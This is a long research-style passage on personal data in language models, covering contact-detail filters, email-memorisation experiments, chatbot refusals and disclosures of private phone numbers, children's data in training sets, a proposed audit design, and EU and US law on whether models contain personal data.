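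A developer who masked every string these rules flag as a plain phone number would also mask three to four harmless strings for each genuine number. Many of these are part numbers, book numbers and values in computer code, which a model needs to read correctly. This gives developers a reason to filter email addresses strictly and phone numbers loosely.

The makers of Dolma used an older set of patterns called WIMBD. Subramani and colleagues found that almost none of the strings it flagged as phone numbers were genuine, so it masks a lot of harmless text. They also found that it couldn't detect numbers written with +1. These results don't show how many genuine numbers it misses overall, because the researchers checked only flagged strings. Measuring that would require reading a random sample of unflagged text.

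Both sets of patterns are written to match North American phone numbers, so they would not reliably catch a Spanish or Israeli one. Neither set covers street addresses, which vary too much for a simple pattern. Filtering a collection this way would give Marsh's phone number some protection but her home address none.

Other developers also filter. The makers of the training text for BLOOM, an open multilingual model, used an early version of such patterns. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, cite Google's open model Gemma 2 as an example of filtering and caution that some sensitive details may remain afterwards. Subramani and colleagues write that the makers of training sets have largely ignored the problem. Most developers of recent models don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't check how well any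 filter worked. The near-absence of contact details from GPT-4.1's answers is consistent with good filtering at OpenAI, but also with the other causes.

Filters also can't explain why public figures dominate, though they are a good explanation for the shortage of identifiers. A pattern for email addresses removes a senator's address and Marsh's alike, and it leaves the senator's religion, party and birthplace untouched. Repetition explains why attributes are concentrated among famous people.

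### Removing one person's details can expose another's

Borkar and colleagues tested whether adding or removing some people's email addresses affects what a model reveals about others. They inserted real addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia passages and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on the result. Each address occurred once, and they first confirmed that the original model didn't produce it. After training, they gave the model 25,000 prompts, each with ten tokens taken at random from Common Crawl, and searched its replies for the inserted addresses. They repeated their experiments five times and also tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B.

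In the removal experiment, the researchers collected every address the model produced, deleted those addresses from the training text and fine-tuned the original model again. Given the same prompts, the new model produced addresses that the previous one had not. The researchers deleted those too and repeated the cycle. By the fourth update, no further addresses appeared. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses, instead of those the model had produced, also made new ones appear.

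Retraining always changes a model slightly, so some new addresses could have appeared by chance. To check this, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the full original text. In every comparison, the models trained after a removal revealed more distinct addresses than these five did.

The likely reason is that the newly exposed addresses were already close to appearing. The original model gave them higher probabilities than the addresses that never surfaced. Suppose that after "Contact Helen", a model ranks the address of an invented Helen Marsden first and that of an invented Helen Marsh second. Greedy decoding produces only Marsden's. If the developer deletes Marsden's address at her request and retrains the model, Marsh's address can move into first place and appear instead.

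In the opposite experiment, adding addresses to the training data also increased the risk to other people. The researchers made ten training sets, containing from 10% to all of the addresses, and trained a model on each. This time they sampled each token at random from the 40 most likely. The model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283, about five times as many. In 41 of 45 comparisons between a smaller and a larger set, the larger set increased the exposure of addresses that both contained. For the addresses in the smallest set, exposure rose by up to about 7.5 times.

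Both adding addresses to a training set and removing them can expose other people, but the two experiments used different decoding rules and measured different things. Total exposure rose as addresses were added, which is a strong argument for filtering everyone's details before training. Deleting a few addresses changed which of the remaining ones appeared, so a developer who retrains to honour one erasure request protects the person who made it but may shift some of the risk to somebody with a similar name.

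Some addresses appeared only after the model had been trained on later text, an effect that Borkar and colleagues call assisted memorisation. It accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses. The trigger was usually text that shared part of a name with the address. The researchers found 177 such addresses across 30 stages of training and five repetitions. When they removed the later text with overlapping names and retrained the model, all but 10 stopped appearing.

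This complicates a recommendation in *Hubble*, which found that models can forget sensitive text that appears only early in training, and advised developers to put it there. A model might forget Marsh's email address and then produce it again after a company fine-tunes the model on a customer list that includes many people called Helen. An audit before the fine-tuning would have missed this risk.

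The size of these effects in a commercial chatbot is unknown. Borkar and colleagues studied only email addresses and packed them densely into a small fine-tuning set, whereas a web crawl spreads them among trillions of other tokens. Part of the rise may also come from guessing, because a model that sees more addresses learns their usual patterns better. Counting the genuine Enron addresses that each model produced from outside its own training set would show how much. The control for random variation makes the removal result more convincing, and that result is enough to show that one person's privacy in a model can depend on other people's choices.

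### Refusals hide a number without deleting it

The third possible cause is trained refusals. In Novak's test in May 2026, Grok would not give out his phone number even when he said it was a matter of life and death. Claude refused after he claimed that Novak had once told him the number and he had forgotten it. Perplexity also refused repeated requests.

The refusals had gaps. Perplexity withheld Novak's number and masked his email address, but gave his username on Signal, a messaging service, which a stranger could also use to reach him. Gemini declined to give Novak's number when asked for it by name, but correctly named him when he asked who owned a particular phone number. The other chatbots did not. Novak gives that number out freely, so the answer did him no harm, but someone with an unknown caller's number could identify a private person in the same way.

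A refusal also doesn't show whether the model has memorised the number. ChatGPT usually failed to complete even passages that Nasr and colleagues had already extracted from it. Borkar and colleagues add that even fine-tuning that isn't meant as an attack can make details from earlier training extractable. A company that adapts a chatbot for its customers could therefore expose details that the original developer's tests missed.

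Refusals don't explain well why public figures dominate, at least for contact details. Novak is a journalist with a public profile, yet four of the five chatbots withheld his phone number. Claude specifically listed journalists among the people whose contact details it would not share. The kind of detail seems to have mattered more than the person's fame, although one man's test can't establish this, and each company may have changed its chatbot since.

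A refusal only partly protects Marsh. It stops a casual stranger who asks for her number by name, and it is the only one of the four causes that can also stop a chatbot from copying the number off a web page during a live search. But it depends on the chatbot recognising that the request concerns a private person. A customer who asks for a pharmacy's number gives the chatbot no reason to refuse, even if the number it gives is Marsh's.

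### Audits start from well-known people

The fourth cause is how audits choose which people to test. GPTKB reaches people through links from other subjects, and everyone in WikiMem has a Wikidata entry. Staufer and Morehouse recruited ordinary people, but only four of their 303 participants tested a phone number. Public figures would dominate the results of most audits even if a model had memorised just as much about everyone else.

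Auditing models on famous people could make the models look either safer or less safe than they are. Famous people are the most likely to have their biographies memorised, so an audit of them overstates how many attributes a model holds about an average person. But it may understate how often models hold contact details. A film star keeps a private number off the web, while a piano repairer publishes hers widely so that customers can call. Even if an audit of film stars found no phone numbers, a model could still have memorised those of tradespeople, doctors in small practices or people who run a village club.

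Auditors are also less able to detect copied text about obscure people. Kandpal and colleagues tested three statistical scores that researchers use to distinguish copied text from new text in a model's output. For heavily repeated sequences, the best score ranked a copied passage above a new one up to 90% of the time. For sequences that occurred once in the training text, all three did little better than chance. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per thousand new passages, the best score identified up to 60% of heavily repeated passages but only 10% of those that occurred once. So if a model repeats something from the only page about Marsh, an auditor without the training text will probably not recognise it as a copy.

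This cause affects only what researchers know about Marsh's exposure and gives her no protection. A better audit would begin with private individuals who agree to take part and whose details are known to be online. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, 2026) describes related ongoing research at the university by doctoral student Yael Eiger, with Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, into how people can use chatbots to find individuals' personal information.

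### Private phone numbers in chatbot answers

The title of that notice comes from a May 2026 article by Eileen Guo in *MIT Technology Review*, which covered the Washington research. The article's cases, and several others from the same year, are the main evidence that chatbots still give out private people's phone numbers. They can't show how often this happens, because only people who receive strange calls would report them. But they show that a number can reach an answer by routes that repetition and training filters don't block.

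Live search is the clearest of these routes, and is probably how ChatGPT found Novak's old number and address. A search tool can find a detail that appears in only one obscure document, which a model would rarely memorise. The chatbot warned that it couldn't verify whether the number was current. When Novak asked for another number in California, it gave him one for a different Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area, so a search can also expose a namesake of the person the user is looking for. It is unknown whether the model also holds Novak's old number in its parameters. Repeating the request with search switched off would help to find out.

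Guo also reported that Gemini returned a Washington researcher's phone number. Gemini is very unlikely to have invented the number, since it belonged to the person named in the question, so the number came from either memory or live search. Live search is more likely, because most researchers have far fewer pages about them than a celebrity, and a search could find the number on a single staff page or old document. However, the answer alone can't rule out memory.

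The case of an Israeli software developer is different because users had not asked Gemini about him. Novak, citing Guo's article, reports that strangers began calling the developer for customer service after Gemini gave out his number. Gemini may have invented digits that happened to be his, linked a number from its training text to the wrong business, or found a web page that listed the number by mistake. Invention or a false link in the parameters seems more likely than accurate recall, since the number did not belong to the business callers wanted. To determine which explanation is right, an investigator would need to know whether Gemini had searched the web for those answers and whether the number had ever appeared on a page about that business.

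Similar errors have affected other products. In Rueda (2026), *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos*, the AI safety researcher Linda Petrini describes cases in which Meta's WhatsApp assistant gave a private individual's number instead of a company's. She also mentions Google's AI summaries, which have shown false customer-service numbers that scammers had planted on the web. Google's software copied those numbers accurately from pages found through live search, so better filtering of training text would not have prevented the errors.

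Fernando, the Spanish engineer, is still the best-documented case. His callers were looking for businesses unrelated to one another. According to Pérez Colomé, they included a man who wanted a used mountain bike, someone asking about an order of mangoes in Toledo, and a Russian cook looking for work at a restaurant.

This variety counts against the simplest version of Fernando's own theory, that the number once belonged to a company. An old listing for a bicycle shop, for example, would explain the mountain bike but not the mangoes. The repetition is also hard to explain by pure chance. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and begin with 6 or 7, so there are at most 200 million of them. If a model picked evenly among them all, two separately invented numbers would match about once in 200 million attempts.

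José Hernández-Orallo's suggestion that models produce some digit sequences more often than others could explain both the variety and the repetition. Millions of people ask chatbots for phone numbers, so even a slight bias could send many of them to the same person, whose case would then be the one to reach the newspapers. But a page in the training text of both companies' models would more easily explain why they produced the same nine digits. A sample number in a website template used by many small businesses would fit all of these observations, though nobody has reported finding such a page. Live search is still the least likely origin, because a Google search for the number failed.

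Rueda attributes such errors partly to the design of Gemini Flash, a small, fast model that is supposedly more likely to fill gaps with invented details. The article gives no measurements to support this. Flash produced most of the answers that Fernando could trace, but this would happen even with an ordinary error rate if Flash handled most of the questions. According to Radar Digital, Google said the model may have invented the number. This may be correct, but it doesn't explain why the same number kept coming back.

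The mistake also exposed the people who contacted him. One woman, who believed she was writing to a clinic, sent Fernando a message about a gynaecological laser treatment and the menopause symptoms that had led her to seek it. He could also see her name and profile photograph. She disclosed health information to a stranger because she trusted the phone number, but no count of memorised identifiers would include her.

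Two tests would narrow down the origin of Fernando's number. An investigator could switch off search and ask Gemini thousands of times for the phone numbers of Spanish businesses that don't exist. If Fernando's number came up more often than others, that would show that the model can assign it to a business without a listing for that business, but not where the model got it. Google could check the source more directly by searching its training text for the number.

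## Checking whether children's data is exposed

The only result about children from a large audit of a language model is a single sentence by Ghosh and colleagues. They searched GPTKB v1.5, a collection of GPT-4.1's statements, for people whose birth date was less than ten years before August 2025. They report finding no privacy concerns for these children in any of the details they had chosen in advance, such as religion, disability and contact details. This is reassuring about children under ten who have their own entries, but it doesn't cover most of the ways a model could expose a child.

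### Who the under-ten check left out

Suppose Helen Marsh, the invented piano repairer from Ohio, has two children, Ruby and Leo, who were 12 and 7 in August 2025. The check excludes Ruby because of her age. It includes Leo only if GPT-4.1 gave him his own entry with a birth date. If his entry has no birth date, nothing marks him as a child. If GPT-4.1 mentioned him only as a value in his mother's entry, he may have no entry at all. GPTKB's *children* relation contains names in some entries and plain numbers in others, so Helen's entry might list "Leo Marsh" or just "2".

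Teenagers are the most serious omission. They are more likely than small children to appear in sports results, school honours and news reports, and many post about themselves. GPT-4.1's training text ends around June 1, 2024, when the oldest child in the under-ten group was eight and the youngest were not yet born. People aged 10 to 17 in August 2025 were between eight and sixteen then, so the text could contain much more about them.

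Ghosh and colleagues don't report how many children they checked. If they checked only 30 and found no exposed data, the true rate of exposure could still be nearly 10%.

Everyone in the group of children has a birth date in GPTKB, so GPT-4.1 had already produced a name and a date of birth for each of them. The list of sensitive details left out birth dates, which are public knowledge for a royal baby but not for most private children. About a fifth of GPT-4.1's statements about people were judged false, so some of the dates will be wrong, and the group probably includes some adults and misses some children.

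Most of these gaps would take little work to close. An auditor could select everyone in GPTKB born after June 1, 2006, who would have been under 18 when the training text ended, then publish the number of people and read all the statements about them. The auditor could also follow the *children* relation from parents' entries to find children without a birth date.

Family links need careful checking, however. Ghosh and colleagues found more than 4,000 family statements that mix up real people and fictional characters. They also took 100 cases where one person was listed as another's spouse but not the reverse, and asked GPT-4.1 for the missing statement. The model gave the expected name in 9% of cases, gave no answer in 13% and made something up in the rest. A model that invents spouses may well invent children too, so an auditor would have to search the web for each name to check whether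 it belongs to a real child.

### Children in training data

No published audit of a text collection appears to count details about minors separately, and the under-ten check appears to be the only audit of a language model that does. Such counts are difficult partly because a page with a child's name often doesn't give an age, and software that finds phone numbers can't tell how old their owners are. The family trees that Subramani and colleagues found in C4 may well list children, but the team did not sort people by age. The closest evidence comes from two collections of captioned images.

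*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a research collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from Common Crawl snapshots made between 2014 and 2022. The team searched the captions in a random 0.1% of the collection for "child" and related words. They found children's birth certificates and passports, and a photograph of a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Such images often came from news articles or blogs, and a parent may have agreed only to that use. They also found a résumé that gave the birth dates of the applicant's children.

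These examples show that the collection contains such details, but not how common they are. Hong and colleagues counted images of children's faces from websites that belong to certification programmes for US children's privacy law. Their sample had 315 images from these sites, and 14 showed a child's face. This suggests that the full collection has about 14,000 such images from these sites, with a plausible range of roughly 8,000 to 23,000. The number from all websites is surely far higher. A search of other sites made for children found mostly toys and cartoons, so children's personal details may appear mainly on sites meant for adult readers.

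The other collection, LAION-5B, has 5.85 billion captioned images, and developers used it to train several well-known image generators. Human Rights Watch's *Brazil* (2024) reports 170 photos of Brazilian children in it, some with names in the caption or the web address. One shows a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers, and the accompanying information gives both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born. Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001% of the collection, or fewer than 5,850 images. It doesn't describe these as a random sample, so the proportion of children's photos among them can't be applied to the rest.

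A follow-up, Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024), puts the total at 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the collection, removed the photos that Human Rights Watch identified. Models already trained on the earlier version keep whatever they learned from those photos.

These findings are only indirect evidence about text models. Both image collections draw on Common Crawl, which is also the source of C4 and much other training text. A news story about a sick child could therefore enter a text collection with the child's name and diagnosis, but a passport number visible only in a photograph would not, unless the developer used software to read text in images. CommonPool's captions come from image descriptions in a page's code, and programs that extract text for language models may discard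 those descriptions. Even if a child's details are in the training text, a model is unlikely to memorise them if they appear only once.

The image evidence matters more directly for models trained on both pictures and text, which are increasingly common according to *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026). LAION disputes that models trained on its collection can reproduce personal data verbatim, but Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which image generators given a caption from their training data produced nearly identical copies of the original picture. Those experiments did not measure how often this happens with photos of children.

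### A father's name and three sons

A chatbot can expose information about children when somebody asks about their parent. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), it answered that he had murdered two sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened. But *AI hallucinations* (2025), by noyb, the European privacy group that filed a complaint for him, reports that the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children.

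The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* describes the origin of the answer as unclear. The correct details could have come from a page in the training text, perhaps a local news item or club newsletter that mentioned the family. They could also have come from Holmen's earlier conversations with ChatGPT, which has a feature that recalls what users have told it. noyb doesn't say in its account whether he had mentioned his sons or had this feature switched on.

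The match could also be due to chance. Suppose that the father in a made-up story of this kind has three children one time in five, and that each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl. He will then have three sons one time in 40. Roughly one Norwegian in 25 lives in Trondheim, so if home towns appear in proportion to population, the story will match a father of three boys in Trondheim about once in 1,000 attempts. That would be a remarkable coincidence for one man chosen in advance, but it is less remarkable for a case that, like Fernando's, reached the news from among hundreds of millions of users.

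OpenAI could test these explanations by asking the same version of the model about Holmen many times, from a new account with web search switched off, and then asking about invented Norwegian men. If three sons in Trondheim came up far more often for Holmen than for the invented men, the model would very probably have memorised something about his family. Outsiders can no longer run this test in the same way on the public product, because OpenAI has since updated ChatGPT to search the web when asked about people.

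The answer harms the boys whichever explanation is right, because anyone who knew the family could have recognised them as the supposed victims. A privacy check like the one on GPTKB would probably miss this case, because the boys appear only as facts about their father and the most harmful part of the answer is false. noyb argues that the answer breaches the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. It asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine.

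### Why children are different

Adults put much of the information about children online. Parents or other relatives had posted some of the photos that Human Rights Watch found, often on blogs or sharing sites where few people saw them and a web search would not ordinarily have shown them. King and Saade describe a similar case involving MegaFace, a collection of more than four million facial images for training face recognition systems. In 2019, reporters traced pictures of young children in it to the people who had posted them on the photo site Flickr. Many of these people were the children's parents, and none knew that developers were using the images.

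Children's data can enter training sets even when a platform bars minors. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) notes that Meta trained its models on public posts and images that included photos of children from adults' accounts. A filter based on the account holder's age would miss all of these photos.

Young children can't legally consent to such uses, and a parent who agrees to a newspaper photo has not agreed to its use in training a model. The child may also later disagree with the parent's decision. Some of the children in MegaFace were teenagers or older when reporters found them, and they were frustrated that others were using their pictures without their consent.

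A memorised detail can also outlast childhood. If a blog post about Leo's epilepsy entered a model when he was seven, the model could reveal the diagnosis to an employer who asks about him when he is 22. Developers replace their models often, which limits this risk, but each new model may learn the same detail from an old copy of the page. CommonPool, released in 2023, includes web snapshots from 2014. Deleting a child's photo doesn't remove a name from its caption in the collection. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the image links failed, but the captions were still there.

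Most children have one advantage over adults in that fewer pages mention them. The exceptions include child actors, the children of celebrities, and child victims of widely reported crimes. News sites may repeat the victims' names and ages hundreds of times. An audit that treats fame as a sign that exposure is acceptable would overlook these victims, as it would the adult victims of hate crimes in GPTKB.

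### Rules on children's data in late 2026

The main US rule implements the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, which protects children under 13. An amended version has applied since April 22, 2026, according to *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk. The rule covers websites and apps directed to children, and other services whose operators know they are collecting personal information from a child.

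Operators already needed a parent's consent to collect such information. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) now also requires separate consent before an operator discloses it to another company, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The agency specified that training AI is not integral. A homework app therefore needs a second consent from Leo's mother before giving his essays to an AI developer. Nordqvist's *US children's privacy rule separates ad data sharing from consent* (2026) describes the separate consent as a current requirement in late November 2026. The amended rule also bans operators from keeping a child's data indefinitely, as Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) notes.

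The rule probably does little about text scraped from the open web. It defines collection as gathering information from a child, but a crawler that copies Helen's blog gathers information about Leo from his mother. Hong and colleagues point out that it is often impossible to tell where a scraped item came from. Ruby would fall outside the rule once she turned 13. In August 2026 Congress was still debating COPPA 2.0, a proposal to extend protection to teenagers, according to Clym's *Children's online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026).

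State laws also have gaps. Hong and colleagues explain that California requires opt-in consent before a business sells the data of anyone under 16, and that Oregon requires consent to process the data of a known child under 13. Both laws exempt information that the person made public or that appeared in widely distributed media. The exemption would often cover a news report about a child, but it is less clear whether it covers a parent's post, because the child didn't publish it.

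The European Union's GDPR covers more, because it applies to personal data on public pages no matter who posted it. Children's data is not one of the special categories in Article 9, although Hong and colleagues list it there in one passage and correctly exclude it in another, but other provisions give children extra protection. Companies that rely on their own "legitimate interests" instead of consent must weigh them against the interests of the people concerned, with particular attention to children. When an online service relies on consent, a parent must give it for a child under 16, though countries may lower that age to as little as 13. People can also demand, even as adults, that an online service erase data it collected from them as children.

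Developers' own policies mostly concern a different source of training text, the conversations people have with chatbots. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the policies of six US companies as of May 2025:

| Developer | Accounts for minors | Training on minors' chats |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not allowed, but no age check at sign-up | No, as it accepts no users under 18 |
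| Microsoft | Allowed | Not for users who are signed in as under 18 |
| Google | Allowed, including some children under 13 | For ages 13 to 18, only if they opt in |
| Meta | Allowed from 13 | Not stated, but likely by default |
| OpenAI | Allowed from 13 | Not stated, but likely by default |
| Amazon | Unclear | Not stated, but likely by default if minors have accounts |

Amazon's entry is unclear because King and colleagues write in their text that it accepts users from age 13, but in their table that it doesn't. "Likely" reflects their interpretation of policies that don't mention the issue. Companies may have since changed their policies.

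These exclusions protect children only when they use their own accounts and give their real age. If Helen asks a chatbot for advice about Leo's epilepsy, the exclusions don't cover the conversation because it is on an adult's account. King and colleagues found that all six companies trained on consumers' chats by default, including Anthropic after a change it announced in August 2025. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers before training. Some of the companies would let Helen opt out, but Leo could not opt her account out himself.

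### How to audit a model for children's details

For a sounder audit, researchers would first need to train a test model on invented children's details, because they can measure memorisation properly only if they control the training text, and they shouldn't put real children's details in it. They would then need to work with families to find out how much information about real children is online.

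*Hubble* offers a template for the first part, since it planted invented biographies at known frequencies before training. *PANORAMA* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2025) uses more realistic text. It describes 9,674 invented people in about 385,000 documents, including forum posts, reviews and marketplace listings. Selvam and Ghosh trained copies of an existing model, Mistral 7B, on documents repeated 1, 5, 10 or 25 times. The models reproduced more as repetition increased, and the rate varied with the type of document. But all the invented people are between 18 and 90, and although some have children, no child has a profile.

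For the audit, researchers would invent children and put their details in the kinds of document where real children's details usually appear, such as a parent's blog, a school newsletter or a local news story. Each child would have a name, birth date, school, home address and health condition. The researchers would plant these details in the training text 1, 4, 16 or 64 times, and leave out a further group of children to measure how often the model guesses correctly. They would also invent an adult to match each child, with equivalent details in the same kinds of document, to test whether the model treats children's details differently.

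The audit would need 30,000 profiles, with 3,000 children and 3,000 adults at each of the five levels, including the group left out. If the model produced none of 3,000 home addresses, the researchers could put the rate for that level below about one in a thousand. They could also usually use samples of this size to detect a moderate difference between children and adults. For example, if the true rates were 10% for adults and 12.5% for children, the difference would be statistically significant in more than four out of five such experiments.

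The average number of copies across the five levels is 17, which gives 510,000 documents. At 200 tokens each, they would add about 102 million tokens, or 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set. *Hubble*'s smaller training set was that size, so the experiment is feasible for a well-funded research group. The researchers would have to make sure that the invented names and addresses didn't match those of real children.

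The researchers would test the finished model by asking about each child by name, then about the child's parent. Asking about the parent matters because Holmen's sons came up in an answer about their father. The researchers should count false statements about the children as well as correct ones, since a test for verbatim reproduction would not detect an invented crime.

The second part would recruit families. With the researchers' help, parents would list what is online about one of their children and count the pages that give each detail. The study would include only one child per family because the same blog posts may mention siblings, who would then not be independent evidence. If the model disclosed a given detail in none of the usual 300 cases, that would put the disclosure rate below 1% only if the detail was online for every child. If one child in five has a school named online, the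 researchers would need about 1,500 families to find 300 such children.

Testing a commercial chatbot on these children would itself create a risk, because each question sends a child's name to the developer. The association probes described earlier would send more, since WikiMem puts the true value into the prompt and LMP2 sends its first two letters. For children, the researchers should instead ask open questions, compare the answers with the true details on their own computers, and use a service whose terms rule out keeping the prompts or training on them. Open questions would miss more memorised details, but it would be hard to justify sending a child's diagnosis to a company to find out whether the company already has it.

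Parents should give permission, children who are old enough to understand the study should also agree to it, and any child should be able to withdraw later. The researchers should publish only totals, and if a chatbot discloses personal information, they should tell the family before anyone else. The study would still miss some of the children most at risk. For example, a parent hiding from a violent former partner is unlikely to volunteer, even though a disclosed address could be especially dangerous for that family.

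The two parts together would allow an estimate that requires far fewer questions about real children. Suppose the families' lists and the test model gave these invented results for the name of a child's school:

| Pages that name the school | Share of children | Rate at which the model gives it | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
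| 4 | 8% | 0.1% | 0.008% |
| 16 | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |

The overall rate would be 0.05%, or one child in 2,000. The test model's rates would apply only roughly to a commercial chatbot, which has far more parameters and training text. But in this example, four fifths of the expected disclosures come from the 2% of children whose school appears on 16 pages. A random sample of 300 families would include only about six such children, so the researchers should recruit more families whose children appear on many pages.

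## Judging the risk that remains

Whether a developer has to act depends on more than the disclosure rate, even when that rate is known exactly. If a model reveals which school one child in 2,000 attends, the developer's duties depend partly on whether the law treats the model itself as personal data, and the urgency depends on what could happen to that child. European regulators have disagreed since 2024 about whether a model is personal data, which determines whether people can demand changes to the model or only to what a chatbot tells its users.

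### Does a model contain personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's parameters contain such data, storing the model counts as processing, and people's rights to see, correct and erase their data extend to the model. If they don't, the law covers only training and the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, takes the second view. Its main argument is that a model's parameters capture only how tokens, or fragments of text, relate to one another. The name "Mia Müller", for example, enters a model as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers as personal data because each relates to a particular person, which the paper argues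 a fragment such as "ller" does not. The paper adds that extracting training text takes skill, money and access to the original text for comparison, while the court counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't require disproportionate effort.

*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an analysis by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, answers the argument about tokens by pointing out that a model holds facts in the combination of its parts, even if no single part contains one. GPT-4o could give Donald Trump's date of birth without any outside source, so the date must be in the model in some form.

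The argument that extraction takes too much effort fails for famous people, because a plain question is enough to get their details. It is stronger for private individuals, because most successful extractions prompted the model with the exact text that preceded a detail on the original page. But a stranger who wants to reach Mia Müller can check a phone number by dialling it, without the training text that a researcher needs to prove memorisation.

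Another German regulator, Baden-Wuerttemberg's, took a different view in October 2024. It noted that numbers used to encode data can still identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. Providers must therefore assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data from a system's output.

### A test for every person in the training text

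The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national data protection authorities, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that models are not always anonymous, and asks authorities to judge each one separately. It considers a model anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant for every person whose data went into its training: that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, and that a query would produce it, whether or not the user intended this.

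Authorities must consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people, given the cost, time and available technology. They must also consider people with direct access to the model, who can bypass a chatbot's filters. The developer has to supply the evidence. A model that fails the test isn't automatically illegal, but the developer needs a legal basis for using it and must respect people's rights. If a model passes, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, even if the developer trained it unlawfully.

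Most audits can't show that a model passes the EDPB's test, which applies to each person. GPTKB listed no home addresses for 1.2 million people, but that result is an average over the people the crawl reached. The EDPB's opinion also sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". On a strict reading, one memorised phone number makes the whole model personal data.

The privacy consultant Ted, in *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, accepts that conclusion and sees no realistic circumstances in which a model trained on the web is anonymous. Ted would by default treat such models as databases that contain personal data. VISCHER objects that everyone who stores a model on a computer would then take on a data controller's legal duties, often without knowing it. This objection supports limiting the duties of people who merely store a model, but it only weakly supports exempting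 the company that trained it.

### Personal data for whom?

VISCHER's own solution makes the answer depend on who is using the model. This relative approach gained support in September 2025, when the Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key. The court held that such coded data can be personal data for the organisation with the key without being personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

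VISCHER compares a model to a vault and the prompt to its key. On this view, a model would hold no personal data for a translation office that uses it only on its own documents, because the office has no reason to ask it about strangers. The provider of a public chatbot must expect questions about public figures, but VISCHER suggests that the provider could claim to hold no personal data about anyone else until users turn out to ask about other people.

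The relative approach makes sense for the translation office, which would otherwise have to answer erasure requests about a file it can't search. It works badly for a public chatbot. Deloitte lacked a key that another organisation kept to itself, but anyone looking for Mia Müller already has her name and can use it to get a chatbot's facts about her. Users can also receive a person's details without asking about them, as Fernando's callers did when they asked for a clinic or a bicycle shop. The EDPB's test covers such cases because it includes data that users obtain unintentionally.

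California avoids the puzzle about tokens by looking only at what a system can output. AB 1008, which amended the state's main privacy law from January 2025, specifies that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. Read literally, this sets a very low bar. VISCHER gives the example of a program that pairs random names with random birthdays, which can generate personal data without containing any. A defender of the law could reply that a person harmed by an output has little reason to care how the software produced it. The rights are also narrower than the definition, because the law exempts much publicly available information and its right to deletion covers only what a business collected from the person, which excludes most scraped text.

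### The EU's unfinished reform

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing the relative approach into the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would no longer have been personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. IAPP's *EU member states leaked digital omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that the Commission cited the *SRB* ruling, but that a draft circulated among member states in February removed the change. In comments from March, collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Austria welcomed keeping the old definition, while Sweden wanted to continue work on a new one.

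The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymised data. Talks on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament has a position. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October. For now, the relative approach therefore rests on the court's rulings, and the EDPB's opinion remains the main guidance on models.

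The Council's text would make it easier to train on personal data. Its Article 88bis treats the use of personal data for AI as a legitimate interest, so companies wouldn't need consent. Member states had opposed a similar article in April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, calls the new version a "digital expropriation" and argues that its safeguards, such as the right to object, merely repeat existing law. White describes the same provisions more mildly, as clarifications accompanied by safeguards. On either account, the article would affect whether a company may train on someone's phone number, but a number that the model then memorised would still be personal data.

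### Why "already public" doesn't settle the matter

A use of personal data can be lawful and still wrong the person concerned. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain how. It judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A flow has five elements: the person the information is about, the kind of information, the sender, the recipient and the terms of sharing. A change in any of these can break the norms, even if the information stays the same.

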